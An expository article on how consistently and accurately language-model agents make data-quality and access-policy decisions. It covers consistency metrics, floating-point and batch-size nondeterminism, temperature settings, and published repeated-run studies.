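# How reliably language-model agents make data-quality and policy decisions when their inputs change

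## What these agents decide and what it means for them to be reliable

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal in several steps, calls tools such as database queries, and makes a decision or takes an action. Organisations have begun to use these agents for two kinds of routine judgement. A data-quality decision is a judgement about whether data are correct, complete, current, duplicated or fit for a stated use, or a repair based on that judgement. A policy decision is a judgement about whether a written rule permits, forbids or sets conditions on a request, an action or a piece of content. Unlike a coded rule, a language model may give different answers to the same case, both by design and for numerical reasons. Its answer may also change when the record, the request or the policy is worded slightly differently.

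In *Evaluating Data Quality Tools*, Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of six data-quality products and found none that uses a language model to check data directly. Two of the six, Informatica and Ataccama, use a model to write rules that ordinary code then runs. Agarwal, Amini and colleagues at IBM (2025) go much further in *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?*. They propose agents that run everything from storage to reporting, while people clarify goals, approve actions that change the state of a system and receive the results. They concede that domain-specific quality rules and regulations scattered over many legal documents remain hard for agents.

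### One record and one request

The German Credit dataset holds about 1,000 loan records, many of which have no entry for the applicant's checking account. Fadlallah, Mubrarak and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment*, built an agent that assesses the quality of tables like this one. The user uploads a table and describes in ordinary language what it is for. Code extracts the column names, data types and share of missing values, and the model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, receives only this summary of the table. One model call interprets the stated use, and another plans what to check. The system then searches a store of earlier, validated plans for the most similar dataset and retrieves its rules and weights. A third model call adapts the rules to the table's columns, and a fourth rejects rules that would not run or make no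 sense for the data. Finally, the agent makes tool calls that run Python and SQL code to apply the remaining rules to every row and compute a score. The agent's decision is this score with a label, and its action is a report with recommended fixes.

Whether an empty field matters depends on how the data will be used. When the user described loan approval, the table scored 65 and was labeled "Needs Attention", because 39.4% of records lacked a checking-account value and 18.3% lacked a savings value. For an audit of discrimination in lending, the same table scored 100 and was labeled "Production Ready", because age, sex and job were complete and the missing account values did not count. Data specialists call this fitness for use. The evaluation had no expert score for comparison, so it shows that the agent responds to the stated use, but not whether 65 is the right score.

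The coded part of this pipeline always returns the same result for the same rules, but the model generates those rules. In one run, the checking step rejected a rule that credit amounts must be present and positive. Amounts in the table ranged from 250 to 18,424, and the model judged the rule too generic. Many data stewards would have kept it, and Fadlallah and colleagues suspect that their check was too strict.

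The right repair also depends on how the data is used. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of films in which the row for *American Ultra* contains "american_ultra", the film's label on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, instead of tt3316948, its identifier in the film database IMDb. The label is an error only because the table's owner chose to use IMDb identifiers, and the basic prompt in the experiments does not include that convention.

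A policy decision passes through similar stages. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes an access controller built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one example, a data analyst requests a table named Transactions_2024 to train a model of customer churn. Two policy passages apply. One forbids raw personal data in modelling and requires tokenisation, which replaces names and account numbers with codes. Under the other, marketing use requires the data protection officer's sign-off for cross-border transfers. The controller extracts the purpose, retention period and sharing from the request, checks the analyst's role and clearance, looks up how sensitive the table is, tests whether the purpose is legitimate and maps the request to the rules. Coded rules called hard gates then override the model whenever their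 conditions hold; one denies any request without a stated purpose. The last stage combines the findings into a decision to approve, deny or approve with conditions. The analyst gets conditional approval but must tokenise the personal data and must obtain the officer's sign-off before any export.

That answer depends on interpretations that a careful reader could dispute. The sign-off rule covers marketing use, yet the walk-through treats the churn model as product analytics and applies the rule anyway. One gate denies personal data for modelling "without protection", and the analyst's request mentioned no protection. The right answer is a denial if the gate applies to the request as filed, but conditional if it applies to the request with tokenisation added. The policy text doesn't settle these questions, so the reader must, and a model has to choose an interpretation again on each run.

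Misreadings do more harm when the agent acts on its own decision. *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), tests customer-service agents that can write to an airline's reservations database. The tools enforce some rules, for example by returning an error when a payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text. Baggage allowances, for instance, vary with membership and cabin, and the agent itself must enter the number of bags to charge for. In *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval*, by Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues (2026), an agent reads the usage policies of several data providers, negotiates a contract and downloads the data. The providers' own software verifies the requester's signed credentials, independently of the agent's reasoning.

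### Four forms of domain shift

Domain shift is a difference between the cases a team used to build or test a system and the cases the system now receives. Its four forms require different responses.

The most familiar form of input change is a new kind of record. Yang and colleagues produced new records in two ways, by collecting real ones from outside the usual benchmark tables and by giving films and hospitals invented names, so that a model could not rely on what it had learned about them in training. Renaming also makes some scores easy to misread. Once the film *American Ultra* has an invented name and a random identifier, nothing in the row determines that identifier and no cleaner could restore it, so a lower score on identifiers reflects lost information. Renaming does not change the candidate years in a row that gives a range instead of a single year, so a lower score on those years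 does reflect the agent's performance.

A change in the share of bad cases can make an agent's flags less reliable, even when the individual cases are familiar. Suppose that an agent flags 90% of the duplicates in a customer file and 5% of the other records. If a fifth of the file is duplicates, 82% of its flags are right. If a clean-up reduces duplicates to 2% of the file, only 27% of its flags are right, though it still flags duplicates and other records at the same rates. Overall success rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, the average is 35%; if it made up only one quarter, the average would be 65%.

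A policy change is different because the right answer changes with it. If the analyst's company dropped the word "marketing" from its sign-off rule, the rule would plainly cover the churn model. An agent that had allowed such exports without sign-off should then stop, and sticking to its earlier decision would be a failure.

Rewording a request doesn't change the right answer. A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription". Grunewald and colleagues gave their agent the same data requests in casual, technical and expert phrasing. Live traffic can combine all four forms of change. For example, a company that opens a service in a new country gets new records, fraud rates, rules and idioms in the same week.

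### Accuracy, consistency, robustness and calibration

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Consistency is how often repeated runs on the same input give the same decision, right or wrong. Robustness is how well decisions hold when the input changes in ways that should not alter the right answer. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of decisions that are right. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat the last three as independent of raw capability, since an agent that always fails on certain tasks can have the same average success rate as one that fails at random. They also score whether an agent takes the same path to its answer, which matters to an auditor even when the answer does not change.

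The table shows three invented agents. Each receives two requests, one it should approve and one it should deny, and has no third option.

| Agent | Chance of a right decision, request to approve | Chance of a right decision, request to deny | Accuracy | Two runs agree | Eight runs all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% | 43% |

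Agent A approves every request, so it is perfectly consistent but always wrong about the second one. Agent B decides by coin toss and has the same accuracy. An organisation could fix A with one coded rule once somebody noticed the pattern in its errors, but B's errors have no pattern. Calibration is a separate matter. If A attached 50% confidence to both decisions, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer still could not tell which one to check. The reviewer would need confidence to be higher on right decisions than on wrong ones, a property that Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination and score separately.

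Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy after a change by accuracy before it, and they cap the result at one. An agent that got ten cases wrong before a rewording and ten different cases wrong afterwards would receive a perfect score, though twenty decisions had flipped. Counting flips case by case detects these changes, as *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does for verdicts on clear items after transformations certified as equivalent.

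### Two formulas

Suppose that an agent faces one fixed case and reaches decision *d* with probability *p_d*. If two runs are independent, the chance that they agree is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$P(\text{two runs agree}) = \sum_d p_d^2$$

If an agent approves a request in 90% of runs and denies it in 10%, two runs will give the same decision 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. So if a researcher rewords the request and 18% of decisions change, the rewording may have had no effect, because 18% would have changed on an identical rerun.

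Published measures put the same behaviour on different scales. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a flip rate as one minus the share of the most common verdict, which gives 10% here. Rabanser and colleagues use (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the chance of success, which gives 0.64; adding one and halving converts this back to 0.82. Their score also distinguishes only success from failure. With three possible decisions, an agent that should approve but switches between deny and conditional counts as consistent on their scale because it fails every time, even though its decisions vary.

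The second formula concerns success on every attempt. If each run on a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ runs succeed}) = p^k$$

At *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 8 this comes to 0.43. Yao and colleagues introduced the measure for agents and called it pass^k, in contrast to pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out the one attempt that works. In access control, retries make a wrong approval more likely. If an agent wrongly approves a forbidden request one time in ten, a requester who submits it eight times has a 57% chance of getting it approved at least once.

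Both formulas apply to one case at a time, so any averaging across cases has to come afterwards. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, the agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 0.8 on an easier task that makes up the rest. Computed per task, the chance of eight successes is 0.75 × 0.2⁸ + 0.25 × 0.8⁸, or about 4.2%, nearly all of it from the easier task. Averaging first gives 0.35⁸, about 0.02%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 200. Averaging first always gives too low a figure when success rates differ between tasks, because powers rise more steeply at higher probabilities. It also underestimates agreement. Two runs of either task both succeed or both fail 68% of the time, but the averaged probability gives 55%.

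In practice nobody knows *p*, and a handful of runs estimates it poorly. When *c* of *n* runs succeed, Yao and colleagues therefore divide the number of ways to pick *k* runs from the successes by the number of ways to pick *k* from all the runs. Nine successes in ten runs give 0.20 for *k* = 8, less than half the 0.43 expected if *p* is 0.9. Such errors cancel out over many tasks, but ten runs are far too few to certify that an agent will decide a single request correctly eight times in a row.

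### Four safeguards and the evidence that bears on them

Organisations rely on four safeguards. The first is a pinned model, which the agent calls by a fixed version name so that the provider's newer versions do not replace it unannounced. The second is low-temperature decoding. Temperature is the setting that controls how often a model picks a token (a word or part of a word) other than its most probable one, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The third is a set of rules, which act either as hard gates over the model's decision or as a fallback that decides when the model fails, times out or abstains. The fourth is human review, which relies on escalation, the passing of a case from the automated system to a person.

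Al Mandalawi and colleagues combine three of these. They set the temperature to 0.3 or below, use ten gates, and return a denial with an escalation note whenever the model call fails or exceeds its time limit. None of the four addresses every property in the table. Greedy decoding could make agent C more repeatable, but agent A would still approve everything. A gate helps only with the cases its author foresaw. A reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. Review also adds to latency, the time from submitting a case to receiving the decision.

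Four kinds of evidence bear on these safeguards. Numerical analysis can explain why identical inputs lead to different outputs, though not how often those differences flip a business decision. Repeated runs measure that frequency, but they reveal errors only if someone has established the right answers. Researchers can attribute a flip to one feature of the input by changing only that feature, provided they also rerun the unchanged input. Observing served models over time can reveal that something changed while the model's name stayed the same, but an outsider can seldom tell whether it was the model or the serving software.

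Deployed systems supply real traffic, but the right answer is usually unknown for cases that nobody reviewed. Ablations, which remove one component at a time, can show what a rule adds on the cases tested. Experiments on reviewers can test whether a person catches the agent's mistakes. Measurements of uncertainty and latency help in deciding which cases to escalate and whether there is time to do so. All of these results also depend on who chose the cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that rankings of agents vary with the task sample, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

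## Numerical analysis: why the same input can give different outputs

### From scores to a decision

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

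The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Dividing the scores by a small *T* widens the differences between them, so the software chooses the highest-scoring token more often. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so greedy decoding skips it and takes the highest-scoring token.

Suppose an agent has read an access request and its next token is either "approve", with a score of 2.00, or "deny", with a score of 1.99. At *T* = 1 the agent approves in 50.2% of runs, and at *T* = 0.1 in 52.5%. At *T* = 0 it always approves, unless a rounding error in one of the scores erases the 0.01 lead. The table gives the chance of approval for this lead and for two larger ones.

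| Lead of "approve" over "deny" | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 58.3% | 73.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% |

At a low temperature above zero, a model therefore almost always picks the most likely option when it is well ahead, but its choice can vary between runs when two options are about equally likely. Al Mandalawi and colleagues' access controller runs at a temperature of 0.3 or below. At 0.3, two runs on the closest case in the table would agree only half the time.

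### How other users' traffic changes the scores

Hosted models return different texts for identical requests at temperature zero, even though the software draws nothing at random, because the scores change slightly between runs.

Models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,230. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. So the total depends on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1.0 gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1.0 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because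 each small number is rounded away. The difference is nearly as large as the lead of "approve" over "deny" in the example above.

The order of addition depends on how much work the graphics processor (GPU) has. Each score depends on sums of thousands of products, and the GPU can divide a sum among its cores. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, one core computes *a* + *b*, another computes *c* + *d*, and the GPU adds the two results. When four requests run together, there is enough work to give each core whole requests, so a single core adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence. The two methods round at different points and can give slightly different totals.

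Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a customer can neither see nor control. Those other users affect only how the GPU divides the work, and their text does not enter the calculations for the customer's request.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the differences to changes in batch size. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish, and Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits each time, which would be unlikely if finishing order mattered. But when it multiplied the first row of a matrix alone, the result differed from the one for that row in a batch of 2,048. A server is therefore deterministic given all the requests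 it is handling, but a customer who sends the same request twice can get different outputs because the other requests may have changed.

Besides batch size, the way a server processes a prompt can vary. Servers cut long prompts into chunks, and they reuse stored results when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that both practices changed the scores in the default modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. A policy agent is likely to encounter both because it often starts every request with the same long policy text.

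### How much the output varies

Thinking Machines Lab tested how often such small changes affect the text by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba. The model produced 80 distinct completions, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two completions chosen at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

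Both birthplaces are correct, so a grader would have seen no difference at that point. For a policy agent, a change of wording matters only if it changes the verdict, and this test had no verdicts.

Yuan and colleagues measured whether models' answers were correct in the NeurIPS paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of maths and programming problems, using greedy decoding. Each model answered the same questions on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

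The largest spread came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger than this standard deviation, which the abstract describes as "up to 9% variation". The test had only 30 problems, so each answer was worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

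Total accuracy on MATH500 was fairly stable, but for more than 90% of the questions, at least one set-up produced a different text. Some answers may also have changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right, which would leave the total unchanged. The study covered small models on maths and code, and part of the variation came from hardware changes that a customer of a single service might never encounter. It shows that greedy decoding does not guarantee the same answer, but its percentages do not measure error rates for policy or data-quality decisions.

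In one of a pair of runs, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 0.01 percentage points, and the answers diverged from there. Under the softmax formula, these probabilities imply that the lead of "know" in the model's scores fell from about 0.125 to about zero. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step on a score of that size could explain the whole change. Such an error could easily reverse a lead of 0.01, as in the approve-or-deny example.

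### Why long reasoning amplifies small differences

A model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it. Once two runs differ by one token, they are continuing different texts, and the later differences no longer come from rounding. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 350 requests one at a time to get reference answers of 512 tokens, then sent the same requests again under normal load. The new answers typically matched the reference for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After it, most matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

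Rounding is also more likely to change a longer output. If it flipped one token in 10,000, for example, independently of the rest, a text of *n* tokens would have a 0.9999^*n* chance of containing no flip. That chance is 99.95% for a five-token verdict, about 90% for a 1,000-token text, and only 37% for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. The rate of flips may well be higher in reasoning models, because Yuan and colleagues found that the two most probable tokens in these models' outputs were often very close in probability.

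Output length varied in the same way. On the AIME problems, the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote for a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 across set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning, the average was 211, though the researchers also capped that model's answers at 2,048 tokens.

In an agent, small differences can also grow from one model call to the next. If one word changes in a database query, the query may return different rows, and the next model call then starts from different evidence. Different reasoning can still lead to the same verdict. Asking the model for only the verdict would give rounding fewer chances to change it, but would also lose any accuracy that reasoning adds on hard cases.

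### What it costs to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the kernels, the small GPU programs that each perform one operation. Its batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With them, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical. The fixed order is slower because the kernels can't always divide each sum in the fastest way. Three groups measured this slowdown on different tasks.

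| Measurement | Default | Batch-invariant | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: time for 1,000 short completions on one GPU | 26 s | 42 s | 1.6 times |
| Gond and colleagues: output with 11 requests running together | 931 tokens/s | 415 tokens/s | 2.2 times |
| Zhao and colleagues: time to generate one token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | 4.6 times |

The Thinking Machines Lab figure includes an improvement to one kernel, without which the run took 55 seconds. In the test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but all 11 slowed down because they shared a batch.

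Two of these groups built faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed, then recompute them in blocks of fixed size before releasing them to the user. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the batch size. Their server processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch with dummy entries to the same size, which was 256 in their tests. This cut the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. The method suits a busy server, because on a quiet one nearly all the computation goes into dummy entries. With a single active request, padding to more than 64 entries made it slower than batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues tested repeatability on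 only eight tokens per prompt, but they required exactly equal probabilities as well as equal tokens.

Another option is higher precision, which makes flips rarer but, unlike a fixed order of addition, doesn't eliminate them. In FP32, a 32-bit format, Yuan and colleagues found that the output text differed for only 2.2% of the MATH500 questions, but they report that FP32 takes twice the memory and running time of BF16. Their compromise stores the model's weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and the text differed for fewer than 3.4% of the questions.

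A setting labelled "deterministic" does not always produce identical scores. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues compared scores bit by bit, using the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang with two choices of attention kernel each. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons under both kernels. With Gemma3-4B, all four configurations failed some comparisons in every category, including batch size, whose effect these modes are meant to remove. Most differences of this kind would not change a token, and the researchers do not call them bugs. Still, an organisation that needs exact repeatability has to test the mode on its own model. Qin and colleagues' own server passed every comparison on seven models, though its guarantee holds only for one fixed combination of model, software and hardware. They also point out that determinism does not ensure correct outputs, since a server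 that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

### Which models still accept a temperature setting

Organisations that run a model on their own servers can make all these fixes. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to make them, and with many recent models they can no longer even set the temperature.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* documentation. Claude Sonnet 5 also dropped the setting (Simon Willison, *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*), and Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject it (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted a temperature in November 2026.

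OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 and most of the GPT-5 series accept only the default temperature of 1. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for checking a model's inputs and outputs against a policy, ran its policy checks at a temperature of 0.001 to make them repeatable, so OpenAI's service rejected the requests, as Pouyanpi (2025) reported in *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models*. The fix removes the temperature setting for these models, and the same checks now run at temperature 1.

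OpenAI lets customers set a temperature on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". Among its newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that effort level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If the same rule applies to the newer models, customers cannot set a temperature on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 without returning an error. A team that sets it to zero there could wrongly believe that it had switched sampling off. Repeating a few requests would not show whether sampling was off, because some variation remains even when the temperature is actually zero.

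Some services also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. A seed makes sampling above temperature zero largely repeatable, because the same draws on the same probabilities pick the same tokens. But the probabilities still shift with the batch. If rounding moved the chance of approval from 50.2% to 50.0%, a draw that fell between the two values would give a different decision.

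### What a low temperature can and cannot do

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling variation. When "approve" leads by 1, this raises the share of approvals from 73% to 100%, and rounding errors of the size seen so far would not reverse the decision. If approval is right, the agent makes the correct decision more often, without slowing down.

If the right answer is "deny", lowering the temperature from 1 to zero makes the agent less accurate. It would deny correctly in 27% of runs at temperature 1, but never at zero.

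A low temperature also doesn't protect against changes in the input. Suppose a customer rewords the request in the first example, and the score for "approve" falls from 2.00 to 1.95 while "deny" stays at 1.99. The chance of approval falls only from 50.2% to 49.0% at temperature 1, but from 100% to 0% at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding can therefore reverse a decision after a small change in the scores when two answers are nearly tied.

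Making greedy decoding deterministic also hides the fact that the top two options are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against forcing models to be deterministic, gives the example of a recipe that greedy decoding completes with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another. With batch-invariant kernels, the same word would appear every time, and the output would not show that the other was almost as likely. For a policy decision, that near-tie is useful information. In a hundred runs at temperature 1, the access request would be approved about half the time and denied the rest, a sign that a person should review it. A hundred runs with greedy decoding and fixed kernels would all approve it.

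## Repeated runs on identical cases

Rounding and sampling can make an agent answer the same request differently. Researchers measure how often its decisions change by giving a model the same input several times and comparing the outputs. Results vary widely on tasks close to data-quality and policy work. In one experiment, 99% of the labels never changed, while in another, fewer than 5% of the final messages matched.

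### Labels on duplicate products

Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether two product records describe the same item. The 2,194 pairs of records came from Abt-Buy, a benchmark made up of two shop catalogues and a human-checked list of true matches. Half the pairs were true matches, and half were random pairs of different products.

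For the consistency test, Shrestha drew 200 of these pairs and asked the model about each one five times at a temperature of 0.7. The model gave the same answer all five times for 198 pairs, and average agreement was 99.7%. If agreement means the share of runs that gave the most common answer, that average fits a four-to-one split on one of the remaining pairs and a three-to-two split on the other. Two randomly chosen runs on the same pair would then agree 99.5% of the time on average.

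Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 unstable labels in a file with a million candidate pairs. Five runs also miss many borderline cases. If the model gives its less common answer to a pair in 10% of runs, all five runs will still agree 59% of the time. The random pairs were also easier to label than those in a real search for duplicates, where many of the candidates look alike.

### Errors that repeat

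Some of the stable labels were wrong. Shrestha scored the model with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of declared matches that are right) and recall (the share of true matches that the model finds). A majority vote over the five runs had an F1 of 0.974. If 100 of the 200 pairs were true matches, that score means five errors. Only two pairs ever varied, so the model must have given the same wrong answer to at least three pairs in all five runs. Voting over repeated runs can't correct such errors. A single run at temperature zero scored 0.969, or six errors under the same assumption, so the vote made one fewer error with five times as many runs.

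The model's F1 on all 2,194 pairs was 0.948 at temperature zero. A simple rule did just as well, with an F1 of 0.950. It divides the number of words two product names share by the number of distinct words across both names, and declares a match if the result is at least 0.2. Shrestha chose that threshold because it gave the best F1 of those tried, which may slightly overstate the rule's performance. But the rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer for the same pair.

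The two methods scored almost the same but disagreed on 131 pairs. Only the rule was right on 67 of these, mostly pairs with the same model code but different descriptions. Only the language model was right on the other 64, mostly pairs with abbreviated names or reformatted codes. Both methods were wrong on another 41 pairs.

The model did better at finding wrong brands. Shrestha took 500 Amazon listings and replaced the manufacturer in about half of them with another real one. The rule for this task flagged every listing whose title did not contain the manufacturer's name. It caught every wrong brand, but its scores imply that it flagged 433 of the 500 listings, 189 of them wrongly. One of these was "SYMC Backup Exec", which Symantec does make. The model recognized many such connections and reached an F1 of 0.833, against 0.721 for the rule. It also missed 39 wrong brands, mostly because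 it accepted unfamiliar publishers as plausible. Real catalogues contain subtler errors than random swaps produce, so the model might miss more of them. Shrestha ran no repeats on this task, and the 99.7% agreement applies only to product pairs.

### Financial tasks at two temperatures

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on three tasks at two temperatures, running each combination 16 times, for 480 runs in total. In one task, the model answers questions about the annual reports of three American banks and cites its source. In another, it turns a request such as "Compute total amount across all transactions" into an SQL database query. In the third, it writes a short message to a client with a required disclaimer. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched. The table gives the number of identical outputs out of 16.

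| Model | Bank reports, *T* = 0 | Bank reports, *T* = 0.2 | SQL, *T* = 0 | SQL, *T* = 0.2 | Client message, *T* = 0 | Client message, *T* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Granite-3-8B | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

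Four of the five models wrote the same SQL every time at both temperatures, but all four varied on the bank reports at a temperature of 0.2. A simple sum has one obvious query, but a model can describe a bank's main risks in many ways.

Most differences in wording would not matter to a bank, so Khatchadourian and Franco also counted factual changes, meaning a different citation or a number that differed by more than 5%. For Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2, the share of bank-report runs with such a change ranged from zero to 37.5% across conditions.

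### Does model size explain the difference?

The difference between 16 identical outputs and 2 is far too large to be chance, but Khatchadourian and Franco's experiment cannot show that model size caused it. They still conclude that larger models are less consistent, recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for all regulated work, and call the variation in GPT-OSS-120B a property of its architecture.

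Each size in the table belongs to a different model family, with its own design and training. Qwen2.5-7B ran on Ollama, which runs models locally, and the other four ran on IBM's cloud service, watsonx. The cloud service alone cannot be the cause of the inconsistency, because Granite-3-8B also ran there and was perfectly consistent at temperature zero. But one service can run different models on different hardware and under different traffic, and Khatchadourian and Franco do not report the GPUs or batch sizes for each model. The numerical work showed that batch size alone can change the text at temperature zero.

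GPT-OSS-120B was also no more consistent at temperature zero than at 0.2. Turning off sampling should normally make outputs more consistent, so the service may not have applied the setting as intended. Alternatively, the outputs may have diverged because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and longer texts give rounding errors more chances to change a word. These runs cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

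Small models are not always repeatable either. Yuan and colleagues' models, which included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were just as small, but their outputs still changed with the hardware and the batch size. Khatchadourian and Franco sent Qwen2.5-7B 1, 4 and 16 requests at a time, and all outputs matched at temperature zero. However, they do not say whether the server combined those requests into one batch, the step that alters the sums.

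A fair test of how model size affects consistency would run several sizes of one model family on the same hardware, with the same software and batch sizes. Running one model on several services would measure the effect of serving. Until someone does this, an organisation has good reason to test the consistency of the exact service it plans to use, but small size alone is not much reason to choose a model.

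### What 16 runs can establish

Sixteen identical outputs do not mean that the next one will be identical. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed share. If a share *p̂* of *n* runs matched, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When every run matched, the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 3.84). For 16 runs, it is 80.6%.

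A model that produces its usual text in only 81% of runs has about a 3% chance of matching it 16 times in a row. If the rate is 95%, the chance is 44%. To raise the lower limit on this rate to 95%, a tester would need 73 runs with identical text, and to raise it to 99%, 381.

Small samples also make comparisons between models uncertain. On the bank reports at temperature zero, Llama-3.3-70B had 12 identical outputs and the two smallest models had 16 each. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large between two equally consistent models would arise about one time in ten. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B had 9 identical outputs with one request at a time, 15 with four and 9 with sixteen. Chance could explain this rise and fall, which is hard to attribute to heavier traffic.

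The interval is also valid only if the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. Sixteen requests sent in a quiet hour are weak evidence of how the agent behaves in a busy one. More runs on one prompt improve the estimate only for that prompt, so a tester has to add other cases to learn about them.

The choice of those cases matters as much as their number, as a prompt change by Shrestha illustrates. The model had overlooked matching product codes, so Shrestha told it to give them more weight and added two worked examples. Shrestha first tested the new prompt on 67 pairs that the model had got wrong and 50 controls. It fixed 28 of the errors and broke only one control. But on all 2,194 pairs, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.914.

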